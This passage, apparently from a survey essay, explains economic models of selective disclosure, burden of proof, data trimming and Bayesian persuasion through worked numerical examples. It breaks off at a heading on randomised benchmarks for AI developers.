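q = (r − θr) / (1 − θr)

With r and θ both equal to one half, q is 1/3. Suppose the firm has ten projects and the manager shows four successes. A naive judge expects half of the other six to succeed and estimates seven successes in total. A judge who assumes the worst estimates four. The correct estimate is six, because a missing project is more likely than usual to have failed but may be unfinished. If the manager learns 90% of outcomes, q drops to about 0.09 and the correct estimate to about 4.5.

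A report that shows little evidence should also leave the judge less certain. *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) predicts that share returns will vary more after a poor disclosure than after a good one. In the ten-project example, a manager who shows two successes leaves eight projects unresolved, and the standard deviation of the total number of successes is 1.33. If he shows eight successes, it is 0.67.

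In Dye's model, a disclosure reveals the firm's value, so only silence calls for scepticism. *News Management and the Value of Firms* (Shin, 1994) lets managers have partial information, which makes disclosures suspect too. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) gives an example with six possible values, numbered 1 to 6, in which the manager proves that the firm is worth at least 3. He would have proved "at least 4" if he could, so a value of exactly 3 becomes more likely. If all six values are initially equally likely and the manager has an even chance of being able to test each threshold, the probability of exactly 3 is 53%, compared with 25% for a naive judge. The probability approaches 25% as the manager's chance of being able to test each threshold falls towards zero, and 100% as that chance rises towards one.

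### Who bears the burden of proof

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, applies the same reasoning to an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the parties submit, but not what they know, so the unravelling argument fails. Shin derives a decision rule that depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

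As a simplified case, suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the plaintiff has proof 90% of the time, and if it is false, the defendant has proof 50% of the time. If neither produces any, the probability that the claim is true falls from 1/2 to 1/6, because this happens 10% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false. The burden of proof is on the plaintiff because the plaintiff was more likely to have evidence. If the two percentages were swapped, the burden would be on the defendant.

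### Evidence without a date

In these models the truth stays fixed, and an advocate with strong evidence has no reason to wait. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) considers a state, such as demand for a product, that switches between good and bad over time. The advocate receives one piece of evidence about the state at a random moment and can show it then or at any later time. He wants the judge's belief that the state is good to be high at all times, but the judge's near-term beliefs matter more to him than later ones.

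If the evidence carries a verifiable date, there is only one equilibrium. The advocate shows good evidence immediately, because waiting cannot make it look fresher. He holds back bad evidence until showing it would leave the judge no more pessimistic than further silence would, because by then the state may well have recovered. If a bad state never recovers, he never shows bad evidence.

Without a date, an advocate can pass off old evidence as new. News outlets do this with old photographs, and salespeople delay closing deals that are ready so that the sales count towards a later period. Suppose the judge is already 95% confident that the state is good and expects the advocate to show good evidence as soon as it arrives. A short delay does the advocate little harm because the judge's belief is already high. When he shows the evidence, the judge thinks it is fresh and becomes certain that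 the state is good, at a later date than if he had shown it immediately.

Kolb and Zhou work out one kind of equilibrium for the case where a bad state is permanent. If the state deteriorates at the same rate as the advocate discounts the future, and the judge starts more than 75% confident, the advocate first holds back all good evidence, then releases it at random times, and eventually shows new evidence as it arrives. If the judge starts between 50% and 75% confident, the advocate skips the first phase. Below 50%, the advocate shows good evidence immediately.

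The minimum principle fails whenever advocates hold back good evidence, because some of those who stay silent then have good evidence. A judge who is as sceptical of silence as she would be if evidence were dated is therefore too pessimistic. Requiring dates helps because good evidence arrives sooner and an advocate can prove that bad evidence is old.

### Influencing what the judge remembers

An advocate can also select evidence from the judge's own memory. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models an advocate who makes favourable memories more likely to come to mind and unfavourable ones less likely, for example by telling an emotional story. The judge knows how the advocate has changed the chances of recall and corrects for it, but she does not know how many memories she has failed to recall.

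Suppose the judge has one relevant memory, which points towards the truth 80% of the time. The advocate raises the judge's chance of recalling it to 90% if it supports the advocate's claim and lowers that chance to 10% if it opposes the claim. If the judge recalls nothing, she should lower the probability of the claim from 50% to 26%, because she would probably have recalled a supporting memory.

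So manipulation can backfire on people with few memories, but it works on people with many and can even make them almost certain of something false. They correct for the number of memories they expect to have forgotten, but in Leung's main model this correction stays limited as favourable memories accumulate. The judge's belief is still right on average across everyone the advocate targets, which limits how common false certainty can be. If the number of memories in the example followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, someone would typically need about 35 memories before the recalled evidence outweighed the correction and favoured a false claim. When each memory is weaker evidence, the required number is closer to the average.

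Leung then gives a politician a choice between disclosing verifiable evidence and manipulating a voter's memory. If the voter needs to be very confident before supporting him, he withholds weak evidence and discloses only strong evidence. Above some level of required confidence, he never discloses anything. The voter then learns nothing from his silence, because he would have been silent whatever evidence he had. This result assumes that the politician cannot both disclose evidence and manipulate memory, and that the strength of his evidence is limited. A politician who could do both would have less reason to hide good evidence.

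### When silence has no worst reading

Silence supports a sceptical inference only if some facts would give the sender more reason to stay silent than others. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives the example of a centrist incumbent who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the voters. Each challenger is equally likely to be the better one. The incumbent can prove which one it is or stay silent, and he only wants to be re-elected. A voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent, so she keeps him unless she is at least 90% sure which challenger is better.

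This game has an equilibrium in which the voter always learns the truth, but in it she must treat silence as strong evidence for one challenger, say the left-wing one. Nothing justifies that reading, because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases.

Gieczewski and Titova propose a test that rules it out. They call each thing the advocate might know a type, and a group of types a coalition. An equilibrium fails the test if some coalition could announce a different disclosure strategy that only its members are able and willing to follow, and that would benefit all of them if the judge interpreted it correctly. Here, both types of incumbent could announce that they will stay silent whatever the truth is. In the only equilibrium that passes, the incumbent stays silent and the voter re-elects him.

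In the model, the advocate wants the same thing whatever the truth is. In equilibria that pass the test, the first group is the types that can get the highest payoff together, the next is the best-placed of the remaining types, and so on. Some games with only three types have no equilibrium that passes.

Under Gieczewski and Titova's test, a judge should still be sceptical of some silences. In another of their examples, an advocate gains by proving high quality but loses if the judge learns anything about a second, unrelated feature. Under the test, high-quality advocates prove their quality and stay silent about the other feature. The judge should therefore treat silence about quality, but not about the second feature, as a bad sign.

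### Should the judge assume the worst?

The rule "assume the worst about what is missing" is correct when all the conditions for unravelling hold. Dye's uniform example shows how badly the rule can perform when they don't. As before, half of all advocates have no proof, and the rest disclose theirs whenever it proves a value higher than the judge's estimate after silence. The table measures accuracy by the average squared difference between the judge's estimate and the true value.

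| What the judge does | Estimate after silence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advocate completely | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| Believes disclosures but learns nothing from silence | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Uses Dye's estimate | 0.41 | 0.057 |
| Assumes the worst | 0 | 0.167 |

If the judge assumes the worst about silence, every advocate with proof discloses it. But the advocates who stay silent are then only those without proof, and she values them all at zero when their average value is 0.50. She would be more accurate if she ignored every advocate and kept her prior estimate of 0.50. Her estimates also violate conservation of expected evidence, because they average 0.25 instead of matching that prior.

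The rule is more accurate when few advocates lack evidence. In this example, it has a smaller error than treating silence as uninformative only if the chance that an advocate lacks evidence is below one in seven, and a smaller error than ignoring the advocate only if that chance is below one in four. Dye's estimate has the smallest error of any fixed response to silence, whatever that chance is.

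Even Dye's estimate is unfair to advocates who have nothing to show. The judge values everyone who shows nothing at 0.41, but those with nothing to show are worth 0.50 on average and those hiding something are worth 0.21. Honest advocates with little data are undervalued in the same way in Gao's model. A judge who is more lenient towards advocates with nothing to show also rewards those who are hiding something.

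These calculations treat the probability that an advocate has no evidence as fixed. If advocates can choose whether to keep records, a judge who is lenient about missing records gives them a reason not to keep any. This is an argument for treating missing records more harshly when any advocate in that position could easily have kept them. It does not justify the same harshness towards someone who could not have obtained the evidence, such as a defendant who was at home alone and so has no witness.

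## How much information survives selection from a large pool

A judge who corrects for selection is not misled on average, but she cannot see what the advocate left out. How much she can learn depends on the size of the pool, how many items the advocate can show, and whether there is a limit to how strong a single item can be.

### The best K of N balls

Suppose, as before, that the advocate shows the K most favourable of N items and the judge assumes that no unseen item is better than the weakest one shown. Farina and colleagues prove that these strategies form an equilibrium in their version of Milgrom's model for every N and K. It is the only equilibrium in which a more favourable message always gets a more favourable response.

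They measure what the judge learns by informativeness, the correlation between the truth and her estimate of it. Informativeness is 1 if she always ends up certain of the right answer and 0 if she learns nothing. Its square is the proportion by which the evidence reduces her average squared error. For the red and yellow urns, the predicted values are:

| Balls the advocate can show | Pool equal to capacity | Pool of 10 | Pool of 50 |
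|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| K = 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

Three balls drawn at random cut the judge's squared error by about half. The best three of ten cut it by 72%, but the best three of fifty cut it by only 6%. A larger pool therefore helps the judge at first and then hurts her. The same happens when the advocate can show only one ball, although the table doesn't show the rise. Informativeness rises from 0.48 with a pool of one to 0.55 with two and 0.59 with four, then falls back to 0.48 with nine.

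Farina and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects, both visible in the earlier table for the single best ball. As the pool grows, imitation makes an A less informative, because a pool from a yellow urn becomes more likely to contain one. Revelation makes a poorer ball a stronger sign of yellow, although such balls appear less often.

When the judge sees one ball drawn at random, A and D balls provide nearly all the information, in equal shares. When the advocate shows the best of ten balls, an A raises the probability of red only to 0.60, and about four fifths of the reduction in the judge's squared error comes from the 18% of cases in which the advocate has no A to show. With fifty balls, even draws from a yellow urn include at least one A in all but one case in 200, so the advocate can almost always show an A, whichever urn the balls came from.

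Showing three balls out of ten is so informative because most advocates with a red urn can show three As, and few with a yellow urn can. Ten draws yield 4.5 As on average from a red urn and one from a yellow urn. In fifty draws, a yellow urn yields five As on average, so most advocates with a yellow urn can also show three As. If the judge could see ten balls from the pool of fifty, only about 2.5% of yellow urns would supply ten As, and informativeness would be about 0.98.

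Farina and colleagues prove that, for a given pool, informativeness always rises with the number of items the advocate can show. If that number stays fixed while the pool grows without limit, informativeness falls to zero. Fishman and Hagerty found in 1990 that, with one item and two kinds of evidence, informativeness need not move in one direction as the pool grows. All these figures assume a judge who corrects perfectly for the selection, but the students who played the judge did not.

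### When stronger evidence is always possible

Informativeness falls to zero in the urn game because no ball is better than an A, so both kinds of advocate send identical messages once they can fill every place with As. Other evidence has no such maximum. For example, a patient's improvement can always be larger than the largest one reported so far.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) study this kind of evidence in *Strategic Sample Selection*. In their simplest case, each result is the true effect of a treatment plus random noise from a distribution the judge knows. A researcher obtains N results and reports the highest. The judge approves the treatment if the reported result exceeds a cutoff, and she can set a higher cutoff if she knows the researcher selected the result.

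The judge can approve a useless treatment (a false positive) or reject a useful one (a false negative). To compare a random result with a selected one, Di Tillio and colleagues set a cutoff for each so that false positives are equally common, then check which gives fewer false negatives. If the selected result gives fewer at every false positive rate, the judge should prefer it, whatever her prior odds and however she weighs the two mistakes.

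Suppose a useful treatment adds 1 to every result, a useless one adds nothing, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the judge accepts a 20% chance of approving a useless treatment, her chance of rejecting a useful one depends on the shape of the noise:

| Noise | One random result | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44% | 18% | 4% |
| Logistic | 39% | 27% | 26% |
| Gumbel | 45% | 45% | 45% |
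| Exponential | 46% | 54% | 54% |

With standard normal noise, the best of ten results is on average 1.54 above the true effect. The judge knows this and can subtract it, which leaves random variation with a standard deviation of only 0.59. For the best of a hundred, the standard deviation is 0.43. Very high normal values are so rare that the best results from different pools of the same size end up close together.

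The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe extreme values such as the highest flood in a year, is the neutral case. In its standard form, the probability that the noise is no higher than ε is

F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε))

The probability that all N noise terms are no higher than ε is F(ε) multiplied by itself N times, and

F(ε)ᴺ = exp(−N exp(−ε)) = F(ε − log N)

The best of N results therefore behaves exactly like a single result with log N added to it. The judge raises her cutoff by log N and decides as accurately as she would from a single result. If collecting results costs money, the researcher gains nothing by spending it, because the judge expected him to select.

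Exponential noise is never negative, so a useful treatment never gives a result below 1. A judge who sees a random result below 1 knows that the treatment is useless, and a useless treatment produces such a result 63% of the time. The best of ten results from a useless treatment is below 1 only 1% of the time, so selection removes the judge's most decisive evidence. Higher values do not make up for this loss, because the best of ten results also varies more than a single result, with a standard deviation of 1.24 instead of 1.

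The general condition is easiest to see on a graph of −log(−log F(ε)) against ε. Going from one result to the best of N shifts the curve down by log N, so each percentile moves to the right along the original curve. Where the curve is steeper, the percentiles are closer together and the reported result is more precise. The curve is a straight line for Gumbel noise, gets steeper to the right for normal and logistic noise, and gets flatter for exponential noise. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a larger pool always helps the judge if the curve steepens throughout, and always hurts her if it flattens throughout. In other words, selection helps if unusually high results are rare enough, and unusually low ones not too rare, compared with a Gumbel distribution.

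They find a similar but stricter condition when the researcher reports several of the best results. The published version, *Strategic sample selection* (2021), also calculates how much information remains as the pool grows without limit. In the example above, the rate of false negatives falls to zero with normal noise but never below 25% with logistic noise.

In one application, a researcher secretly gives a new drug to the healthiest patients and uses the sickest as the control group. If the noise is normal and the judge knows how many patients the researcher chose from, she learns more about the drug than from an honest random assignment of the same size. But if researchers publish only results above a fixed threshold, a judge facing normal noise learns less from each published result than from an unselected one, even if she knows the threshold. This is because the threshold does not move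 with the true effect, as the best of ten results would.

These findings compare selected results with the same number of random ones. The judge would still be better off seeing every result. With normal noise, the average of all ten results would have a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the best one. The benefit of selection depends on the far tail of the noise, which judges rarely know much about. Normal and logistic noise look similar near the middle, but in the example the best of a hundred results leaves over six times as many false negatives with logistic noise as with normal noise.

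With normally distributed noise, the researcher's selection makes the judge better informed, but this does not always help the researcher. A judge who is inclined to reject treatments approves more of them because she can trust a high result more, while one who is inclined to approve treatments rejects more of them because she can more easily recognise the useless ones.

### When the judge misjudges the extent of selection

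The calculations so far assume that the judge knows N, the size of the pool. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the pool size tends to hurt her, but that a selected result can still be better than a random one. Suppose the noise is normal and the researcher is equally likely to have obtained one result or ten. If the judge uses a single cutoff and again accepts a false positive rate of 20%, she rejects 41% of useful treatments. She would reject 31% if she knew the pool size each time, and 44% if she always saw a random result.

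With Gumbel noise, uncertainty about the pool size N can only make a judge's inference worse. A larger pool raises the reported result in exactly the same way as a better treatment would, so a judge who does not know N cannot tell the two apart.

A judge who doesn't suspect selection usually does much worse. Suppose the noise is normal, useful and useless treatments are equally common, and the judge considers both mistakes equally bad. She believes each result is random, so she approves any treatment with a result above 0.5. If she were right, she would approve 69% of useful treatments and 31% of useless ones. But if the researcher is reporting the best of ten results, she approves almost all the useful treatments and 97.5% of the useless ones.

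Di Tillio and colleagues find that a judge who strongly favours rejection can benefit from selection she knows nothing about. Suppose she considers a false positive twenty times as bad as a false negative, and so approves only treatments with results above 3.5. With random results, she approves 0.6% of useful treatments and 0.02% of useless ones. With the best of ten, she approves 6.1% and 0.24%. The benefit of approving an extra 5.5% of useful treatments outweighs the harm of approving an extra 0.2% of useless ones, even when each false positive counts twenty times. Her cutoff is so strict that she rejects nearly every useful treatment when results are random, and the researcher's selection partly offsets this.

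### Trimming a large dataset

In the models above, the advocate can show only a fixed number of items. Without that limit, he can trim his data to look like a complete dataset from a better state, as in the earlier example of 1,000 balls cut to 222. Gao works out what a judge can still learn when every advocate trims his data as well as he can.

In Gao's example, a developer wants to show that an algorithm for predicting rain is good. Each day in the record has one of four outcomes:

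| Outcome | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% |
| Predicted rain, it rained | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% |
| Predicted dry, it rained | 10% | 10% |

Suppose a developer has 900 days of data from a poor algorithm: 360 correctly predicted dry days, 180 correctly predicted rainy days, 270 false alarms and 90 days of unexpected rain. If he keeps all the correctly predicted dry days and cuts the other groups to 120, 60 and 60, he can show 600 days in exactly the proportions of a good algorithm. He can't show more than 600 because correctly predicted dry days are 1.5 times as common with a good algorithm, so imitating one takes 1.5 times as much data as he shows.

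The judge can therefore learn nothing from the proportions, since everyone shows the same ones. She can learn only from the amount of data. Suppose good and poor algorithms are equally common and no developer has more than 900 days of data. In Gao's example, the most likely amount is half the maximum, and the probability falls steadily to zero on either side. The judge's beliefs are then:

| Days of data shown | Probability that the algorithm is good |
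|---|---|
| 300 or fewer | 0.31 |
| 360 | 0.40 |
| 450 | 0.57 |
| 540 | 0.73 |
| 600 or more | 1 |

When a developer with a good algorithm has 300 days of data and shows all of it, the judge's probability that the algorithm is good falls from 0.50 to 0.31. When a developer with a poor algorithm has 810 days of data, deletes a third of them and shows the remaining 540, her probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Only about 22% of good algorithms come with enough data to convince the judge completely. On average, her probability ends up at 0.61 for good algorithms and 0.39 for poor ones, an informativeness of about 0.47. If she had known how much data each developer started with, she would have identified every algorithm correctly.

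Gao also shows that every developer does worse if the judge expects larger datasets, because she suspects that more of the data is missing. A small research group can lose credibility just because large datasets have become common in its field.

Deletion also changes which observations are worth recording. In a random sample, a false alarm would be the most informative outcome, because it is three times as common with a poor algorithm as with a good one. But developers can delete false alarms, so the judge learns nothing from their absence. Only correctly predicted dry days matter, and the judge would learn just as much if the other three outcomes were recorded as a single category.

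A more detailed record can help if it isolates something that poor algorithms rarely achieve. Suppose the correctly predicted dry days include cloudy ones, which make up 30% of a good algorithm's record and 10% of a poor one's. If developers had to record cloud cover, imitating a good algorithm would take three times as much data instead of 1.5 times. The share of good algorithms with enough data to convince the judge completely would rise from 22% to 78%.

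*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) finds a similar result in a model where each person decides what to disclose to a successor. As communication becomes easier, people conceal everything except the most favourable kind of evidence, the signal with the highest likelihood ratio.

With more than two possible states, a worse state can be easier to disguise than a better one. Gao adds a medium-quality algorithm that fails to predict rain on only 5% of days, compared with 10% for the good and poor ones. Because this algorithm produces so few of these failures, its developer needs twice as much data as he shows to imitate a good algorithm, while a developer with a poor algorithm still needs only 1.5 times as much. If both have 900 days of data, the developer with the poor algorithm can show 600 days that imitate a good one, compared with 450 for the other developer, and the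 judge ends up with a higher opinion of the poor algorithm.

Gao treats datasets as so large that chance variation disappears, and proves that results for finite datasets approach this limit. According to *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, the latest manuscript, from July 2026, also ranks ways of generating data by how well they serve the judge.

In Gao's example, the judge already gets her best equilibrium outcome, and she could do no better by announcing in advance how she would respond to each dataset. Reading the data more cleverly therefore won't help her. She needs outside information about how much data the developer started with, or at least a limit on the share he could have deleted. In the rain example, knowing that nobody could have deleted as much as a third of the data would rule out the imitation.

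## Fixing the procedure before the evidence is seen

A judge who cannot learn what an advocate omitted may still be able to settle, before anyone sees the evidence, how the parties will gather it, report it or respond to it. Economists call this commitment. An advocate can commit to carrying out an investigation and reporting all the results, and a judge can commit to a rule about what will persuade her.

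### An advocate who commits to an investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies how much an advocate can gain when the judge knows which investigation he ran and sees its result. The advocate is a prosecutor, and he and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He can choose whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

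Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that is imprecise in a particular way. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but it also points to guilt for three out of seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
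| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants whose results point to guilt are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 out of 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge's beliefs are correct on average. Her probability of guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and zero in the rest, which averages to the prior of 0.3. But the investigation doesn't make her decisions more accurate. If she acquits everyone, she is right about 70 of 100 defendants. With the investigation, she is still right about 70, because she convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. Her 30 errors are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones. Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence won't make her expect to do worse, and the prosecutor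 has chosen an investigation that doesn't make her expect to do better.

### Finding the best investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the prosecutor's problem by working with the judge's beliefs instead of with tests and witnesses. They prove that some investigation can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, so conservation of expected evidence is the only limit on how the prosecutor can change the judge's beliefs.

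Let v(μ) be the prosecutor's payoff when the judge's probability of guilt is μ. Here v is 0 if μ is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. If an investigation leaves the judge with one of two beliefs, the prosecutor's average payoff lies on the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph of v, at the point directly above the prior. The most he can get is given by the concave envelope V, the lowest concave curve that never falls below v. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph:

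V(μ) = 2μ if μ ≤ 0.5
V(μ) = 1 if μ > 0.5

At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6. The ends of the straight section, 0 and 0.5, are the beliefs that the best investigation produces. Since they have to average to 0.3, the judge must end up at 0.5 in 60% of cases. Bayes' rule then gives the investigation itself:

P(result | state) = P(state | result) × P(result) / P(state)

For an innocent defendant and a result that points to guilt, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

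The same method works for other payoffs. The advocate gains from an investigation whenever V is higher than v at the prior. If v is concave he does best to reveal nothing, and if it is convex he does best to reveal everything.

The method also shows how much the judge's standard of proof matters. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation leaves her either certain that the defendant is innocent or 90% sure that he is guilty. She convicts 33 defendants out of 100, of whom about three are innocent, and about 97% of her verdicts are right. So a judge who considers both mistakes equally bad would gain by committing to the 90% standard before the prosecutor chose his investigation. The commitment would have to be binding, because once she saw the result she would want to convict whenever she was more than 50% sure of guilt.

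### What the judge has to know

The prosecutor's case differs from selected evidence because there is no hidden pool. The judge knows which investigation he ran and sees what it found. Knowing which investigation he ran matters more than seeing the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcomes are the same if the prosecutor sees the result privately and can withhold it, as long as he cannot forge it and the judge knows which investigation it came from. She can then treat a missing result as unfavorable to him. But if he can secretly run ten investigations and show her one, she faces the same problem as the judge in the urn game.

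Some real settings come close to this kind of commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A soft drink company that runs a public taste test lets its customers see both the test and the result. The model is useful even without commitment, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating gains the advocate more. If 30% of defendants are guilty and the standard is 50%, a judge who reads the evidence correctly will convict at most 60% of defendants on average. A judge who finds that she has convicted 80% over many cases can tell that she is misreading the evidence, even if she doesn't know how prosecutors select it.

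In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play both the advocate and the judge, and reproduced the classic results in settings that included courtroom dialogue. They built the advocate's commitment into the game, so their experiments do not test whether an advocate would keep it.

Much of the literature on "robust persuasion" is about how to protect the advocate, rather than the judge, from uncertainty. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), for example, the judge is experienced and knows how many defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor is inexperienced and doesn't, so she looks for an investigation that will serve her well without that knowledge.

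### A judge who commits to a rule

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a judge who commits to a rule for accepting or rejecting a request. In one example, a job applicant describes his performance in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of his former employers. Suppose his score in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire him only if the two scores add up to at least 1. He knows both scores, wants the job whatever they are, and can show her only one.

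Suppose the employer announces that she will hire anyone who can show a score of at least z, where z is at least 1/2. She will reject some deserving applicants because both their scores are below z. She will also hire some undeserving ones who have one score above z and a very low score in the other job. Her probability of making a mistake is

(2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)²

If the threshold z is 1/2, she never rejects a deserving applicant, but she makes a mistake one time in four. She would do equally well if she ignored what the applicant said and always checked the first job. The best threshold is 2/3, which reduces her chance of a mistake to one in six.

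The thresholds 1/2 and 2/3 correspond to two ways of reading the evidence. A naive employer treats the score x as if she had picked it at random. The other score could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the applicant deserves the job with probability x, and she hires him if x is at least 1/2. An employer who realises that applicants show their better score knows that the other is between 0 and x. For scores above 1/2, the applicant then deserves the job with probability (2x − 1)/x, which reaches 1/2 when x is 2/3.

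No other rule, however complicated, can do better than one mistake in six. Suppose a deserving applicant has scores of 0.6 and 0.6, and two undeserving ones have scores of 0.6 and 0.27, and 0.27 and 0.6. If the employer would hire the deserving applicant after checking one of his scores, then one of the other two could make the same claims and pass the same check. Her probabilities of making a mistake about these three people therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein show how to sort half of all possible applicants into trios like this one, without any overlap. The employer must get at least a third of that half wrong, which is one applicant in six.

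### When commitment adds nothing

The best rule the employer can announce is the one she would follow anyway if she read the applicant correctly. Glazer and Rubinstein prove more generally that when a judge can check one of two qualities and there are finitely many possible applicants, she always has an optimal rule that she would be willing to follow without committing to it in advance.

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) find the same when the judge chooses an amount instead of accepting or rejecting. Their example is a dean who wants to pay each professor what they are worth. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without commitment, those with good evidence show it and get 90. The others show nothing and get their average value, 50.

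The dean would like to pay professors with bad evidence less than those with none. But they will reveal bad evidence only if she pays them at least as much as she pays those who stay silent. Paying them more would give the higher salary to the professors who are worth less, so the best policy she can commit to is to pay both groups 50, as she would have done without committing.

Hart and colleagues show that this equivalence can fail without any one of several conditions. The main ones are:

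- An advocate can always reveal everything he has. If he can pass for someone with less evidence, he can also pass for anyone whom that person could pass for.
- Every advocate wants the highest possible response, whatever his evidence shows.
- Whatever the judge believes, she has a single best response, and does worse the further she moves from it in either direction.
- Advocates reveal everything if they have nothing to gain by hiding it, and there is a tiny chance that they reveal everything regardless.

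The last condition rules out bad equilibria. In one equilibrium of a variant of the example, no professor shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone 60, because she would interpret good evidence as a sign that the professor was hiding something bad. The dean would gain by announcing a better policy.

Commitment can also help if advocates want different things. Suppose half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, everyone stays silent and gets 45, so the dean is wrong by 15 every time. If she commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, the professors with bad evidence reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. She pays them what they are worth and is wrong by 15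 only for the others. This works only if she is bound by the policy, since she would rather pay a silent professor 60.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the equivalence to several advocates, such as departments competing for one post that a dean has to fill. The dean gains nothing by committing to a policy or by making random choices. This requires that one department's private information reveals nothing about another's, and that each department can present all its evidence. The result still holds when some advocates want the opposite of what others want, but it does not cover the more complicated preferences of the professors who wanted 50.

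Suppose each department's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and each has proof half the time. As in Dye's example, the dean values a silent department at 0.41. One optimal policy is to pick a favoured department in advance and give it the post unless another department proves a value above 0.41. In that case, the dean gives the post to whichever department proves the highest value.

The equivalence also holds for the large datasets that Gao studies. Hart and colleagues apply it to the right to silence. They argue that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences when a defendant withholds information, because promising not to could not make verdicts more accurate. The argument assumes that the court knows how often innocent defendants have nothing to show, and that it cares only about accuracy.

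In all these models, the advocate already has his evidence, so the judge's rule can affect only what he shows. The 90% standard of proof helped because it changed which investigation the prosecutor ran. To gain more from commitment, a judge therefore has to change what evidence exists or who chooses what to show.

### Registering studies in advance

Preregistration requires researchers to describe a study publicly before they collect data. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medical research as an especially clear example of commitment. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and drug companies must submit their trial designs to the US regulator in advance.

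The judge can learn from a register how many trials there are, which is the pool size she usually lacks. If she also knows that a trial has finished, she can treat a missing result as unfavourable, and the company gains nothing by hiding it. If she doesn't know, the company may have nothing to report, like a silent manager in Dye's model. Deadlines for reporting results help her distinguish a hidden result from one that doesn't exist yet, but only if companies meet them.

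A company can still choose a design that suits it when registration is required. Even if the prosecutor registered his investigation in full and reported the result as promised, the judge would gain nothing from it.

Banning selection can leave a judge worse off if it means she sees less data. In the earlier example with normal noise, the judge rejected 44% of useful treatments when she saw one random result, but only 18% when she saw the best of ten. If she saw all ten and took the average, she would reject about 1%, without getting more false positives. So requiring the researcher to report all ten results would help her a lot, but limiting him to collecting one would be worse for her than letting him select, provided she knows about the selection.

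Di Tillio and colleagues show that a judge who could forbid selection may also prefer to allow it because a researcher who expects to gain from selection is more willing to pay to collect data at all. In other cases, such as the earlier Gumbel noise example, the researcher would prefer a ban because it would save him the cost of collecting extra results that don't benefit him.

### Random checks

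A judge can also make the advocate describe all his evidence before she chooses which part to check. Suppose a job applicant has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and deserves a new job if at least two went well. The employer can check only one of the three. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rule without random checks is to hire anyone who can prove that the first or second job went well, which leads to a mistake one time in four.

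The employer does better if she asks the applicant to name two jobs that went well and tosses a coin to decide which to check. Deserving applicants always pass. Applicants with only one good job have to lie about another, and pass half the time. They make up three eighths of all applicants, so the employer makes a mistake three times in sixteen.

Random checks are most useful when an item reveals nothing on its own. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradicted each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness is equally likely to have told any of ten stories, independently of the other. Without random checks, the best rule gets 9% of cases wrong. If the lawyer has to state both stories and the judge checks one at random, the error rate falls to 5%.

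Random checks can do worse than a fixed threshold. In the example with two scores between 0 and 1, an undeserving applicant can tell the truth about one score and lie about the other, and will be hired half the time. Since half of all applicants are undeserving, the employer makes a mistake one time in four, compared with one in six under the 2/3 threshold. These figures assume that an applicant caught lying loses only the job; a further penalty would deter some lies.

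When there are two qualities, random checks also let the judge keep the probability of a mistake to at most 1/3, knowing only whether more than a third of applicants are deserving. If a share δ of applicants is deserving, rejecting everyone leads to a mistake with probability δ, and checking at random leads to one with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The judge can therefore reject everyone when δ is at most 1/3 and check at random otherwise.

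### Randomised benchmarks for AI developers

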